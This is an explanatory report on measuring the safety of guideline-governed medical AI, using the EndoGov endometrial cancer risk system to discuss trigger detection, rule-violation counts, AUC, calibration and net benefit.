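# Measuring the safety of guideline-governed AI: trigger exposure, rule enforcement, end-to-end outcomes and calibration

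## What a guideline-governed AI system is

A guideline-governed AI system combines a learned model with a set of written rules that the system's output must obey whenever they apply. The model handles tasks that nobody knows how to specify as rules, such as interpreting a microscope image. The rules come from a document that already has authority over the decision. In medicine, this is usually a clinical guideline, in which professional societies set out how doctors should classify and treat a disease. The model and the rules often give the same answer. When they differ, the system must follow the rules, regardless of the model's confidence.

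In this report, "governance" means applying rules while the system runs, and the governance layer is the code that matches rules to a case and imposes their result before the system releases an answer. The word more often refers to laws, standards and company policy. In *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of work on AI agents, governance defines what a system ought to do, and a separate layer called orchestration applies some of those obligations while the software runs.

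Not every rule is suited to run-time enforcement. Koch and Wellbrock treat a requirement as a candidate if software can observe the relevant event, decide without too much ambiguity whether the rule applies, and step in early enough. The rule "If the laboratory found this mutation, the patient is low risk" easily meets these conditions, but clinical guidelines also contain instructions that don't, such as counseling patients carefully about their options.

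### Three ways to combine a model with rules

EndoGov, a research system from April 2026, assigns patients with endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) to risk groups. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the system's design with two simpler ones. In the paper's notation, x is all the evidence about a patient and D(x) is the decision.

The simplest design is a single learned model:

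D(x) = f(x)

Training adjusts f to make few errors on average across all patients, and the design has no step that enforces rules. A rare but decisive fact, such as one mutation, is weighed against a large amount of other evidence. Dai and colleagues use the term "logic blind spot" for the error that can result, in which a model that does well on average still breaks a rule in a small group of patients for whom the guideline already specifies the answer. They acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test training methods that give such groups extra weight, and that these methods might reduce the problem.

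A rule wrapper adds a correction at the end:

D(x) = R(f(x))

The model produces an answer, and R overwrites it if a rule requires a different one. Taken literally, the formula gives R only the output of f. If that output is only a risk label, no rule about a mutation can match, so a working wrapper needs separate access to the facts. Dai and colleagues object mainly that the wrapper changes the final label without recording whether the software detected the decisive fact or how it resolved a conflict between rules.

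EndoGov uses a split design:

D(x) = G(P(x), R)

P converts the raw evidence into structured reports. R is now a list of rules stored as data, and G applies those rules to the reports to produce the decision. Testers can then check whether P's facts are accurate, whether R matches the published guideline, and whether G follows the rules. Dai and colleagues also hypothesize that the same architecture could be used for another hospital or disease by replacing R.

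The wrapper and the split design are more similar than their formulas make them look. Given the same facts and rules, both can give the same label to any patient whom a mandatory rule covers. The split design's advantage for safety evaluation is that an outsider can find out which part failed.

### Risk tiers and tumour subtypes

After surgery for endometrial cancer, doctors have to decide whether to add radiotherapy or chemotherapy, and the decision depends heavily on how likely the cancer is to return. The current European guideline sorts patients into four tiers. ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), its pocket edition from the European Society of Gynaecological Oncology, gives these thresholds and recommendations:

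| Risk tier | Estimated risk of recurrence within five years | Main recommendation after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 8% | no further treatment |
| Intermediate | 8–14% | consider brachytherapy (radiation from a source inside the vagina) |
| High–intermediate | 15–24% | external radiotherapy of the pelvis |
| High | 25% or more | external radiotherapy and chemotherapy |

EndoGov encodes earlier guidelines, from 2021 and 2022, that use the same four tier names. A patient whom the system wrongly places in the top tier may go through unnecessary chemotherapy and radiation, and one whom it wrongly places in the bottom tier may miss treatment that would have helped.

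The tier depends partly on how far the tumour has spread (its stage) and how abnormal its cells look (its grade), and partly on which of four molecular subtypes it belongs to. *TCGA Molecular Prognostic Groups of Endometrial Carcinoma* (Arciuolo, Travaglino and colleagues, 2022) traces the four subtypes to a 2013 study by The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large project to map the genetics of tumours. POLEmut tumours carry a mutation in the gene POLE and made up about 7% of that study's cases. MMRd tumours, about 28%, have lost part of mismatch repair, one of the cell's systems for correcting errors in copied DNA. p53abn tumours have an abnormal p53 protein and behave aggressively. The remaining tumours have "no specific molecular profile" (NSMP). This group is the largest, at about 40%, and the least uniform. The outlook for its most common tumour type ranges from as good as POLEmut to as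 bad as p53abn.

POLEmut is the subtype that makes endometrial cancer a hard test for a learned model. POLE encodes the working part of an enzyme that copies DNA. According to the review *Molecular Classification of Endometrial Carcinomas*, mutations in its exonuclease domain disable error correction, so further mutations accumulate. In *Interpretation of somatic POLE mutations in endometrial carcinoma*, León-Castillo, Britton and colleagues (2020) measured a median of 268 mutations per million DNA letters in tumours with the most common POLE mutations, compared with 2.1 in tumours with neither a POLE mutation nor the DNA instability typical of MMRd.

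POLEmut tumours often look dangerous under the microscope. About half of those in the TCGA study were high-grade, and some contain giant, badly deformed cells. Yet in the studies that Arciuolo and colleagues review, between 92% and 100% of patients with POLEmut tumours remain free of progression. They explain that the large number of mutations causes both the alarming appearance and, in some tumours, a secondary p53 mutation, and that neither then has any clinical significance. The mutations also create many abnormal proteins that attract immune cells, which may be why patients do well, although one group found that the immune response did not independently predict the outcome.

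The guideline therefore ranks the findings. *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma* (Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues, 2025) classify a tumour with a pathogenic POLE mutation and abnormal p53 as POLEmut, even if mismatch repair has also failed. They assign POLEmut tumours to the low-risk tier in stages I and II, when the cancer has not spread beyond the womb, and describe the risk as uncertain in stages III and IVA because data are scarce.

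Not every POLE mutation makes a tumour a POLEmut cancer. Of 23 tumours with a mutation outside the exonuclease domain, León-Castillo and colleagues found only one with the genomic pattern of a true POLEmut cancer. They urge a conservative approach to the diagnosis because it can lead doctors to withhold treatment. Pathologists can use tissue stains to identify MMRd and p53abn, but no stain reveals a POLE mutation, so finding one requires sequencing the gene.

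### One patient, from evidence to label

Patient TCGA-AP-A051 has a POLE mutation and a tumour that looks like high-grade serous carcinoma, an aggressive type. Dai and colleagues report that a conventional model, which combines all the evidence, predicted high risk.

EndoGov begins with P, which has three independent modules. The pathology module turns the microscope slide into a list of numbers and compares it with the average list for each known tumour type. The molecular module takes the subtype from direct test results if the record contains them. Otherwise it infers the subtype from RNA, which shows how active each gene is. The clinical module extracts the stage and similar details from the patient's record. In this case the reports conflict because the pathology module finds serous, high-grade morphology and the molecular module finds a POLE mutation. G then works through four steps.

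1. It converts the reports into a fixed set of fields, among them subtype, stage, histology (the tumour's type under the microscope), grade and depth of invasion.
2. It searches a database that links twelve executable rules to the guideline passages behind them, and collects every rule whose conditions the fields satisfy. The POLE rule matches. By the published rule table, serous histology satisfies another rule, one that assigns high risk.
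3. It compares priorities. Each rule carries a whole number, and the smallest number wins. The POLE rule has priority 1 and the histology rule priority 4, so the provisional label is low risk. G does no averaging, and further signs of aggressive morphology would not change the result.
4. A validator recalculates the label that the rules require from the same fields and compares it with the provisional one. Here the two agree. If they did not, the validator would correct the label and record why.

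The output is a low-risk label with an audit record that names the rule, the path to the decision and the source of the molecular finding.

Now suppose the molecular module had missed the mutation. The POLE rule would not match, the histology rule would still apply, and the label would be high risk. The validator would accept the label because it works from the same incomplete fields, and the audit record would show a correctly applied rule. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the validator can block an output that contradicts a matched rule but cannot recover a fact it never received. A fact that makes a rule apply, like the POLE mutation, is a trigger. Trigger exposure means detecting the trigger correctly and delivering it to the governance layer.

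### Hard and soft paths

This patient's case took the hard path, where a mandatory rule determines the decision. The large language model that EndoGov uses elsewhere does not affect the decision on this path, and the program sets its stated confidence to 1.0. In the main group of 541 patients, 279 cases ended on the hard path. The p53 rule determined 166 of them, an advanced-stage rule 54, the POLE rule 49, and the rules for histology and stage IVB five each.

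The other 262 cases, all NSMP (143) or MMRd (119), took the soft path, where no mandatory rule fires and the system has to weigh several findings together. EndoGov first uses deterministic code to look up the combination of findings in a guideline risk table. It uses the language model, GPT-4o in the main version, only if the confidence of that lookup falls below a threshold. The model then reasons over the guideline passages that the database returns.

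Patient TCGA-D1-A17N shows the difference. The tumour was NSMP, early-stage and of moderate grade. The pathology module suggested high–intermediate risk (confidence 0.5), the molecular module intermediate (0.6) and the clinical module low (0.9). No single finding could override the others. The system retrieved 20 guideline excerpts and used the table entry for the tumour's subtype, stage and grade, which gives low risk and matches the reference label.

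The 541 patients come from TCGA's endometrial collection. The reference labels classify their tumours as 48 POLEmut, 147 MMRd, 158 p53abn and 188 NSMP. EndoGov had direct molecular results for 365 patients and used RNA instead for the other 176. Dai and colleagues also tested the system, without retuning it, on 95 patients from CPTAC, a separate tumour research programme. They derived the CPTAC reference labels from the same guideline tables that EndoGov encodes. Agreement with those labels indicates that the rules carried over to new data, but it cannot confirm that the assigned risk was clinically right.

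The hard path applied to 52% of cases in TCGA but only 18% in CPTAC (17 of 95). Part of the drop occurred because the system misclassified some p53abn tumours as NSMP, so the share of patients protected by a mandatory rule depends on detection as well as on the mix of patients.

### Several targets instead of one score

Studies of medical prediction models usually report discrimination, meaning how well a model separates patients of different risk. Dai and colleagues propose to evaluate "governance as a layered property" and to report further targets next to it:

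- Trigger exposure: did the fact that makes a rule apply reach the governance layer?
- Governance-layer reliability: once the fact had arrived, did the output obey the rule?
- End-to-end safety: how often does the whole system still fail a patient whom a mandatory rule covers?
- Calibration: when the system states 90% confidence, is it right about 90% of the time?
- Grey-zone behaviour: how well does it decide ambiguous cases, which no mandatory rule settles?

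The correctness of the rules is not a separate item, although the same paper notes that testers can check R against published guidelines. A system could enforce a mistranscribed rule every time and still do well on governance-layer reliability. The grey zone needs its own measure because it held 262 of the 541 TCGA patients and no mandatory rule applies there, so a count of broken mandatory rules would miss any errors in those cases.

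## Discrimination, and what it leaves out about safety

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly. It requires a definite label for each patient, so if a model outputs probabilities, somebody first has to choose the threshold at which the label changes. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. Pick one patient at random who has the condition (a positive) and one who doesn't (a negative):

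AUC = P(the positive scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores tie)

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) calculate the AUC and accuracy of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 434 women with malignant tumours and 460 with benign ones, which makes 199,640 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. The AUC was 0.91, so the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 91% of those pairs. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 710 of the 894 women correctly, an accuracy of 79%.

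EndoGov has four risk tiers instead of two classes, so Dai and colleagues report a macro AUC, an average over classes. The usual method treats each tier in turn as the positive class and the other three as negative. Both accuracy and AUC compare EndoGov's output with a reference tier, not with what later happened to the patient.

### Rare groups disappear in an average

Of the 541 patients in the main TCGA group, 48 have POLEmut tumours. A model that got all 48 wrong and everyone else right would have an accuracy of 493/541, or 91%. That is higher than the 90.4% reached by the best conventional model that Dai and colleagues tested.

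AUC can hide the same failure. Suppose 200 of the 541 patients are truly high-risk and 341 are not (these proportions are invented). A model ranks everyone correctly except the 48 POLE patients, whom it places above 100 of the high-risk patients and below the other 100. Only 4,800 of the 68,200 pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.93. Yet any threshold low enough to catch every high-risk patient also labels all 48 POLE patients high-risk.

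Ordinary training can produce this kind of model because it minimises the average loss, a numerical penalty for errors, over all patients. There are about ten other patients for every POLE patient, so an adjustment that lowers the others' average loss by one unit can raise the POLE patients' average loss by nearly ten units and still improve the overall average. Dai and colleagues add a second cause of what they call the "logic blind spot". A microscope slide supplies a great deal of evidence about the tumour's appearance, which can swamp the single sparse signal from the mutation. Neither cause makes the error inevitable, since a sufficiently flexible model that receives the mutation as a clear input may be able to fit both groups.

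In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model therefore performed worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

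Even a model with a very high AUC can perform worse on some groups of cases. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Some large gaps are harmless, though. A third model, for X-rays of the limbs, had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, a finding they consider rarely significant or unexpected. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which groups matter.

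Finding those groups was the hard part in radiology. A specialist who labels subgroups in advance may overlook an important one, and a specialist who reviews errors afterwards may miss a rare pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a clustering algorithm, which partly separated the chest-drain cases but did little on the limb X-rays. Testers of a guideline-governed system have an advantage because each mandatory rule already defines a group of patients to count separately, such as POLE patients.

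### Thresholds and the scale of the scores

Doctors need a threshold to turn a predicted probability into a treatment decision. Those who use ADNEX before surgery often choose 10%. Women at or above that risk have advanced cancer surgery, and women below it have a more conservative operation. Choosing 10% implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91 whichever threshold they choose, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value is high enough by itself to call a model useful.

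Accuracy does depend on the threshold, but it gives both kinds of error the same weight. At 10%, ADNEX missed 20 malignant tumours and flagged 164 benign ones. Compare a hypothetical model that misses 60 and flags 100. Its accuracy is higher, at 82%. To take the unequal harms into account, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

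TP is the number of malignant tumours the model flags, FP the number of benign ones it flags, n the number of women, and t the threshold. At t = 10%, each unnecessary operation counts one-ninth as much as a correctly flagged cancer. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 and the hypothetical model 0.41. Giving every woman advanced surgery without using a model yields 0.43, so the hypothetical model is worse than no model, even though it is more accurate than ADNEX.

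Van Calster and colleagues found a real example of this when they corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which were too low for these patients. The correction improved every measure that reaches its best value only when the probabilities are right, but it made accuracy at the 10% threshold markedly worse.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.91 if every ADNEX probability were divided by ten. But a woman with an 80% probability of cancer would then have a score of 8%. Practically all 434 women with cancer would fall below the unchanged 10% threshold and get a recommendation for conservative surgery. Testers therefore have to check separately whether the stated probabilities are right, which is the subject of calibration.

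When the mandatory POLE rule applies, the patient is low-risk whatever the model's score, so no choice of threshold changes the result. General guidance on performance measures does not cover such rules. Van Calster and colleagues ask researchers to report AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that list. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, likewise find that expectations in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now extend beyond discrimination to calibration and performance at the thresholds doctors use.

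None of the recommended measures counts broken rules. Net benefit is also an average over all patients, so it would fall by only 0.03 if a system wrongly sent all 48 POLE patients for treatment at a threshold of 25%. Testers can see these violations when they look at the trigger cases alone.

### AUC against rule violations

Dai and colleagues did this for 224 TCGA patients whose trigger had reached EndoGov's governance layer. They compared EndoGov with three fusion models, which are learned models that merge microscope slides with molecular data. One of them, TransMME, also uses the clinical record. They then ran controls that combine rules with simpler components. All the systems in this table were tested on the same 541 patients:

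| System | Accuracy | Macro AUC | Violations among trigger cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porpoise (fusion) | 0.886 | 0.898 | 7.1% |
| MCAT (fusion) | 0.893 | 0.901 | 7.8% |
| TransMME (fusion) | 0.904 | 0.908 | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.460 | 0.579 | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o with rules added afterwards | 0.529 | 0.640 | 0.0% |
| Rules only | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.93% |
| Hard rules plus logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.968 | 0.0% |
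| EndoGov | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.93% |

The fusion models had AUCs near 0.90 and broke a mandatory rule for roughly one trigger patient in fourteen. Their order by AUC is not their order by violations, since MCAT ranks above Porpoise on AUC but broke more rules. I wouldn't

 make much of that reversal, though. The two models differ by 0.003 in AUC and by one or two patients in violations, so chance could easily have produced it. The rates themselves are also approximate: 6.4% and 7.8% match no whole number of patients out of 224, which suggests an average over several test runs or a different denominator. And Porpoise and MCAT are simplified versions that Dai and colleagues built for the comparison, so the figures do not describe the original models.

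The controls are better evidence. GPT-4o with rules added afterwards broke no rules, so it would score perfectly on a measure of violations alone, yet its AUC was 0.640. Adding the rules raised its accuracy from 0.460 to 0.529, or about 37 more patients classified correctly. GPT-4o alone had broken a rule for about 39 patients, so the rules seem to have corrected those cases and improved little else. If the rule gave the reference label in all 224 trigger cases, the system classified only about 62 of the other 317 patients correctly. That is about one in five, while random guessing among four tiers would get one in four.

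The system that combines hard rules with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that handles the cases without a hard rule, also had no violations, but its AUC was 0.968. The same violation rate therefore occurred with both a poor AUC and an excellent one. Similarly, EndoGov and the rules-only system both had a violation rate of 0.93%, but their AUCs were 0.973 and 0.828, respectively.

AUC and rule violations are related. GPT-4o alone had the lowest AUC and the most violations, and a model that separates patients well will often agree with the rules even if it wasn't given them. But neither measure determines the other, and AUC doesn't determine accuracy either. EndoGov's AUC is only 0.005 higher than the logistic-regression system's, yet it classified about 32 more patients correctly.

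### Was the comparison fair to the fusion models?

When the record included a POLE result, EndoGov could read it directly, whereas the fusion models received numerical summaries of molecular data. Perhaps the fusion models violated the POLE rule only because they lacked that result.

Dai and colleagues tested this with an equal-information control. They gave the fusion models each patient's molecular subtype, encoded as four numbers, with a one for the correct subtype and zeros for the rest. In the versions with a gate, a component that learns how much weight to give each input, violations fell from 7.8% to 3.3% for MCAT and from 7.1% to 1.4% for Porpoise. Missing information therefore probably explains a good part of the original gap. The remaining difference between Porpoise's 1.4% and EndoGov's 0.93% is about one patient in 224.

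Accuracy fell sharply. The gated models reached only about 0.71, and when Dai and colleagues appended the four numbers without a gate, MCAT fell from 0.893 to 0.679 and TransMME from 0.904 to 0.461. This is strange, since a model can learn to ignore an input that doesn't help, so a correct and highly informative one should not lower accuracy. A lookup table that assigned each subtype its most common tier would exceed 50% accuracy. Nearly all POLEmut patients belong in one tier and nearly all p53abn patients in another, which accounts for about 206 of the 541 patients, and the table would be right for at least a quarter of the patients in the other two subtypes. TransMME did worse than this even though it had other inputs as well as the subtype.

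The most likely explanation is a training problem. Dai and colleagues kept the training settings unchanged after adding the new input, and those settings may no longer have suited the models. The control shows only that these particular models did not reliably obey the rules, even with the subtype available. It does not establish their interpretation that EndoGov's low violation rate comes from its architecture. A well-tuned model trained on the same structured fields, without any rules, would be a stronger baseline.

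The other weak point is that some training methods remain largely untested, such as losses that favour small groups or penalise broken rules directly. In the arithmetic above, counting each POLE patient about ten times would remove the incentive to sacrifice accuracy on that group. Dai and colleagues argue that methods which build rules into training need enough examples of the patients concerned, and that POLE patients are scarce. This scarcity is a reason to expect difficulty, but only an experiment could show how much of the problem would remain. Reweighting can also distort the model's probabilities, because the model learns as if POLE tumours were ten times as common as they are.

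Even after a successful result, evaluators would still need to count violations. A working hard path applies the rule to every patient whose trigger it receives, but a learned model that breaks no rules in one test set may still break them for other patients. Dai and colleagues likewise say that models trained in these ways would still need explicit compliance checks.

### Good predictions can accompany harmful decisions

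A model can make patients worse off while its AUC stays high or even rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy in end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would help most.

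In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. If the hospital stops treating the second group, only 20 of its members survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because growth rate now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply.

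Conversely, if doctors give an effective treatment to the patients whom a model marks as high-risk, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, and the AUC may fall because the model helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with one binary patient feature, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Hospitals are more complicated, so the proofs establish that the problem can occur but not how often it does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, as the best test, a cluster randomised trial in which some caregivers receive the model, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes.

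This feedback does not affect EndoGov's reported AUC, which measures agreement with reference tiers in existing records, but it does limit what anyone can infer from that AUC. Even if a system reproduced the tiers almost perfectly, patient benefit would still depend on the treatment that follows.

### Where discrimination still matters

Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUC misleading when a condition is rare, although some researchers have advised against using it in that case. AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, whether the condition is common or rare. Van Calster and colleagues also reject a popular replacement, the area under the precision–recall curve, for medical decisions, because it changes with how common the condition is and does not directly count patients whom the model correctly clears.

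A guideline-governed system needs good discrimination wherever no mandatory rule decides the case. For EndoGov, the hardest such patients are those with NSMP tumours, among whom the AUC was 0.747 for rules only, 0.859 for hard rules plus logistic regression, and 0.944 for EndoGov. Rescaling the probabilities cannot raise the AUC, because it leaves the patients in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues suggest looking for additional predictors when discrimination is poor. Testers also need to measure discrimination again in each new population, since the fusion models' AUCs fell to 0.56 or lower on the CPTAC patients.

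Within the POLEmut and p53abn groups, by contrast, AUC is almost uninformative. Nearly everyone in each group belongs in the same tier, so there are few pairs of patients from different tiers to compare. For these patients, the important discrimination happens earlier, when the molecular module distinguishes the subtypes.

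## Trigger exposure: whether the system notices that a rule applies

A mandatory rule can protect a patient only if the governance layer learns that it applies. To test this step, evaluators compare the triggers that the system reported with the triggers that were really there. For a given trigger, every patient belongs in one of four cells:

| | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| System reports it | true detection (TP) | false trigger (FP) |
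| System does not report it | missed trigger (FN) | correct silence (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

trigger sensitivity = TP/(TP + FN)

trigger specificity = TN/(TN + FP)

positive predictive value = TP/(TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of real triggers that the system detects. Specificity is the share of patients without the trigger for whom the system reports nothing. Positive predictive value is the share of reported triggers that are real, which is what a doctor reading "POLE mutation found" wants to know.

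If the system misses a trigger, a lower-priority rule or the soft path decides the case. If it detects a false trigger, it applies a rule that doesn't apply to the patient, and EndoGov reports a confidence of 1.0 when it does this. Which error is safer depends on the rule. The POLE rule lowers a patient's risk tier and the p53 rule usually raises it, so missing a POLE mutation tends to cause overtreatment, while missing a p53 abnormality tends to cause undertreatment.

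Predictive value also depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%, and 70 of 1,000 patients have a POLEmut tumour. It detects about 67 of them and wrongly flags about 37 other patients, so only 64% of its positive results are correct. If 400 of the 1,000 patients had a POLEmut tumour, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 94%. Evaluators should therefore report predictive value separately for each trigger.

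### EndoGov's trigger audit

Dai and colleagues audited 212 cases with dominant triggers (POLEmut or p53abn). EndoGov exposed 201 of these triggers and missed 11, a sensitivity of 94.8%. Every wrong final label in the audit followed a missed trigger.

The number of false triggers is less clear. The audit table lists eight and the discussion lists twelve (one POLEmut, three MMRd and eight p53abn), but neither count reproduces the reported specificity of 96.1%. The wider molecular audit covered 529 patients, which leaves 317 without a dominant trigger. Eight false triggers would therefore give a specificity of 97.5%, and twelve would give 96.2%. However, the twelve include three MMRd errors, and MMRd is not one of the audit's two triggers. Excluding those errors leaves nine false triggers and a specificity of 97.2%.

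The total of 212 cases also doesn't match either set of labels. EndoGov's main reference labels contain 206 patients with POLEmut or p53abn tumours, and a second set contains 197. Dai and colleagues say the 212 cases remained after they excluded 12 borderline ones from 224 "trigger-exposed" cases. But a group containing only patients whose trigger had reached the governance layer could not include 11 missed triggers, so one of the descriptions must be wrong. Excluding borderline cases may also have raised the measured sensitivity, since these are probably the hardest to detect.

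The audit supports a sensitivity of about 95%, but readers can't work out a more exact figure. Publishing a four-cell table for each trigger would fix most of these problems.

An evaluator who checked only the final labels would have recorded at most one error from the twelve false triggers. Dai and colleagues report in one passage that all twelve patients still received the right risk label, and in another that eleven did. The labels were right because the false subtype happened to lead to the same tier as the true one. They warn against relying on this coincidence, because a false p53abn trigger in a low-risk NSMP patient would cause overtreatment.

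### DNA results and RNA inference

EndoGov's final label was right for 98.6% of the 365 patients whose molecular subtype came from DNA-based results or other direct tests, and for 85.2% of the 176 patients whose subtype had to be inferred from RNA. Dai and colleagues attribute the 13.4-point difference to that inference.

The two groups contain very different patients, though. By the main reference labels, the direct-test group included all 353 patients with POLEmut, MMRd or p53abn tumours and 12 NSMP patients, while all 176 patients in the RNA group were NSMP. NSMP is also the hardest subtype for EndoGov, so the difficulty of these cases could explain some or even most of the gap.

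More seriously, if no patient in the RNA group had a POLEmut or p53abn tumour, as the same arithmetic suggests, the comparison does not test whether RNA inference can detect those triggers. The absence of these tumours would also be hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' statement that all 26 errors in the RNA group came from confusing p53abn with NSMP.

A better experiment would be to hide the direct test results of patients who have them, infer their subtype from RNA and compare the two answers. In a related result, Dai and colleagues found that matching RNA profiles to the average profile of each subtype, when used alone, identified the right subtype only 9.1% of the time. Random guessing among four subtypes would be right 25% of the time. Unless the 9.1% reflects a fault in the test, RNA inference is a much weaker trigger detector than the 13.4-point gap suggests.

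The CPTAC results support the same conclusion. EndoGov made 15 errors there, all in p53abn tumours that it had passed on as NSMP, and Dai and colleagues report correct labels for only 5 of 20 p53abn cases. If those 20 are all the p53abn cases in the group, as their wording suggests but doesn't quite confirm, trigger sensitivity for p53abn was 25% at best. The 94.8% sensitivity comes from one collection of patients with unusually complete molecular records, so a hospital that doesn't routinely sequence tumours can't assume it will get the same result.

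Three gynaecological oncologists who reviewed 20 of EndoGov's outputs wanted cases that rely on RNA to be flagged more prominently for mandatory human review. Two of them also said that the label showing the source of the molecular finding affected how much they trusted it. Evaluators should therefore report trigger sensitivity separately for each source.

### The reference standard for a trigger

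Counting missed triggers requires knowing which triggers were present. Dai and colleagues use more than one source to establish this, and the results differ a great deal depending on the source.

In one analysis they derive the true subtype from the biomarker fields in the patient's record, checking POLE first, then mismatch repair, then p53, and calling the rest NSMP. EndoGov's molecular module applies the same order to the same fields. Detection then looks perfect (the predictive values here are calculated from the published counts):

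| Subtype | Real cases detected | False triggers | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLEmut | 48 of 48 | 1 | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| MMRd | 147 of 147 | 3 | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| p53abn | 158 of 158 | 8 | 97.9% | 95.2% |

Unlike the pooled 96.1%, these specificities follow from the twelve false triggers. But a sensitivity of 100% shows only that the software copied the fields correctly. If a laboratory overlooked a mutation, the trigger would be missing from both the record and the reference label, so the miss would not be counted. The separate audit, which found 11 missed triggers, is more informative.

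False triggers can go uncounted in the same way. The biomarker fields mark 48 of the 541 patients as POLEmut. A second set of labels, from TCGA's later PanCanAtlas project, covers 530 patients and marks only 35. Even if all 11 patients without a PanCanAtlas label were POLEmut, the two sources would still disagree about at least two tumours. The published rule requires a confirmed "POLE ultramutation", whereas the molecular module checks whether the POLE field is set to "mutated". Mutations outside the exonuclease domain rarely produce a true POLEmut cancer. If one of them set the field to "mutated", the tumour would be POLEmut in both EndoGov's output and the reference label, so the false trigger would not be counted.

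An independent reference standard would need new sequencing or specialists who interpret each variant without seeing EndoGov's output. Either costs more than reusing a database, but the expense is justified for a rule that can lead doctors to withhold treatment.

### Counts for each rule

EndoGov has seven hard rules in its published table, although the discussion says five. Of the 279 hard-path decisions, none came from two of the seven:

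- An exception for p53abn tumours in stage IA that have not invaded the muscle of the womb. It assigns high–intermediate risk instead of high.
- A rule for MMRd tumours in stage II or later, which also assigns high–intermediate risk.

The benchmark therefore gives no visible evidence that either rule works. An overall sensitivity figure could not have shown this, because a rule that never fires adds no cases to the numerator, and adds none to the denominator either if the audit doesn't look for its trigger.

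The zero for the MMRd rule looks like a fault. The main labels include 147 MMRd patients, of whom 119 took the soft path and 28 the hard path. The histology rule decided only five cases in the whole group, so rules for stage III or later must have decided at least 23 of those 28. All 23 also meet the MMRd rule's conditions. The published table ranks the MMRd rule (priority 3) above the stage rules (priority 4), so the MMRd rule should have decided these cases. Either the running code differs from the table or the log records the wrong rule.

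The zero for the p53 exception is ambiguous because Dai and colleagues trace two wrong labels to this exception, so it may have taken effect without appearing in the log. The exception is also hard to trigger correctly, because the system has to get three facts right: abnormal p53, stage IA and the absence of invasion. If each fact is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. Testers who measure each field separately will overestimate how often all of a compound rule's inputs are correct.

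Even a plausible number of firings does little to show that a rule fired for the right patients. The POLE rule fired 49 times, for 48 real cases and one false one, and the p53 rule fired 166 times, for 158 real cases and eight false ones. A reader who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect the errors. For each rule, an evaluator needs the number of patients who met its conditions, the number for whom it fired, and the number who fall in both groups.

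### Hospital alerts that stopped firing

Hospitals have used rules that depend on triggers for decades. Their record systems issue alerts when, for example, a patient takes a particular drug or has a particular test result. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system, because the rule still used the old code. The medical advice was still correct, and patients were still taking the drug. ThinkReliability (2016), a consultancy that analysed the case, dates the failure from November 2009 to February 2013. A second alert, for lead screening in children, stopped after somebody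 edited the rule by accident.

The other two failures produced unwanted alerts. In one, a software upgrade caused many spurious alerts. In the other, a fault in an external drug classification system led an alert to recommend antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one, probably because the software failed to recognise the drug they were taking. A rule that requires something to be absent can trigger falsely when the system fails to detect that it is present.

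Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers. Of those who responded, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had one at least every year. The survey was preliminary and could count only malfunctions that somebody had noticed. Alerts that fail to fire are particularly hard to detect, because a doctor who receives no alert usually has no reason to suspect that one was due.

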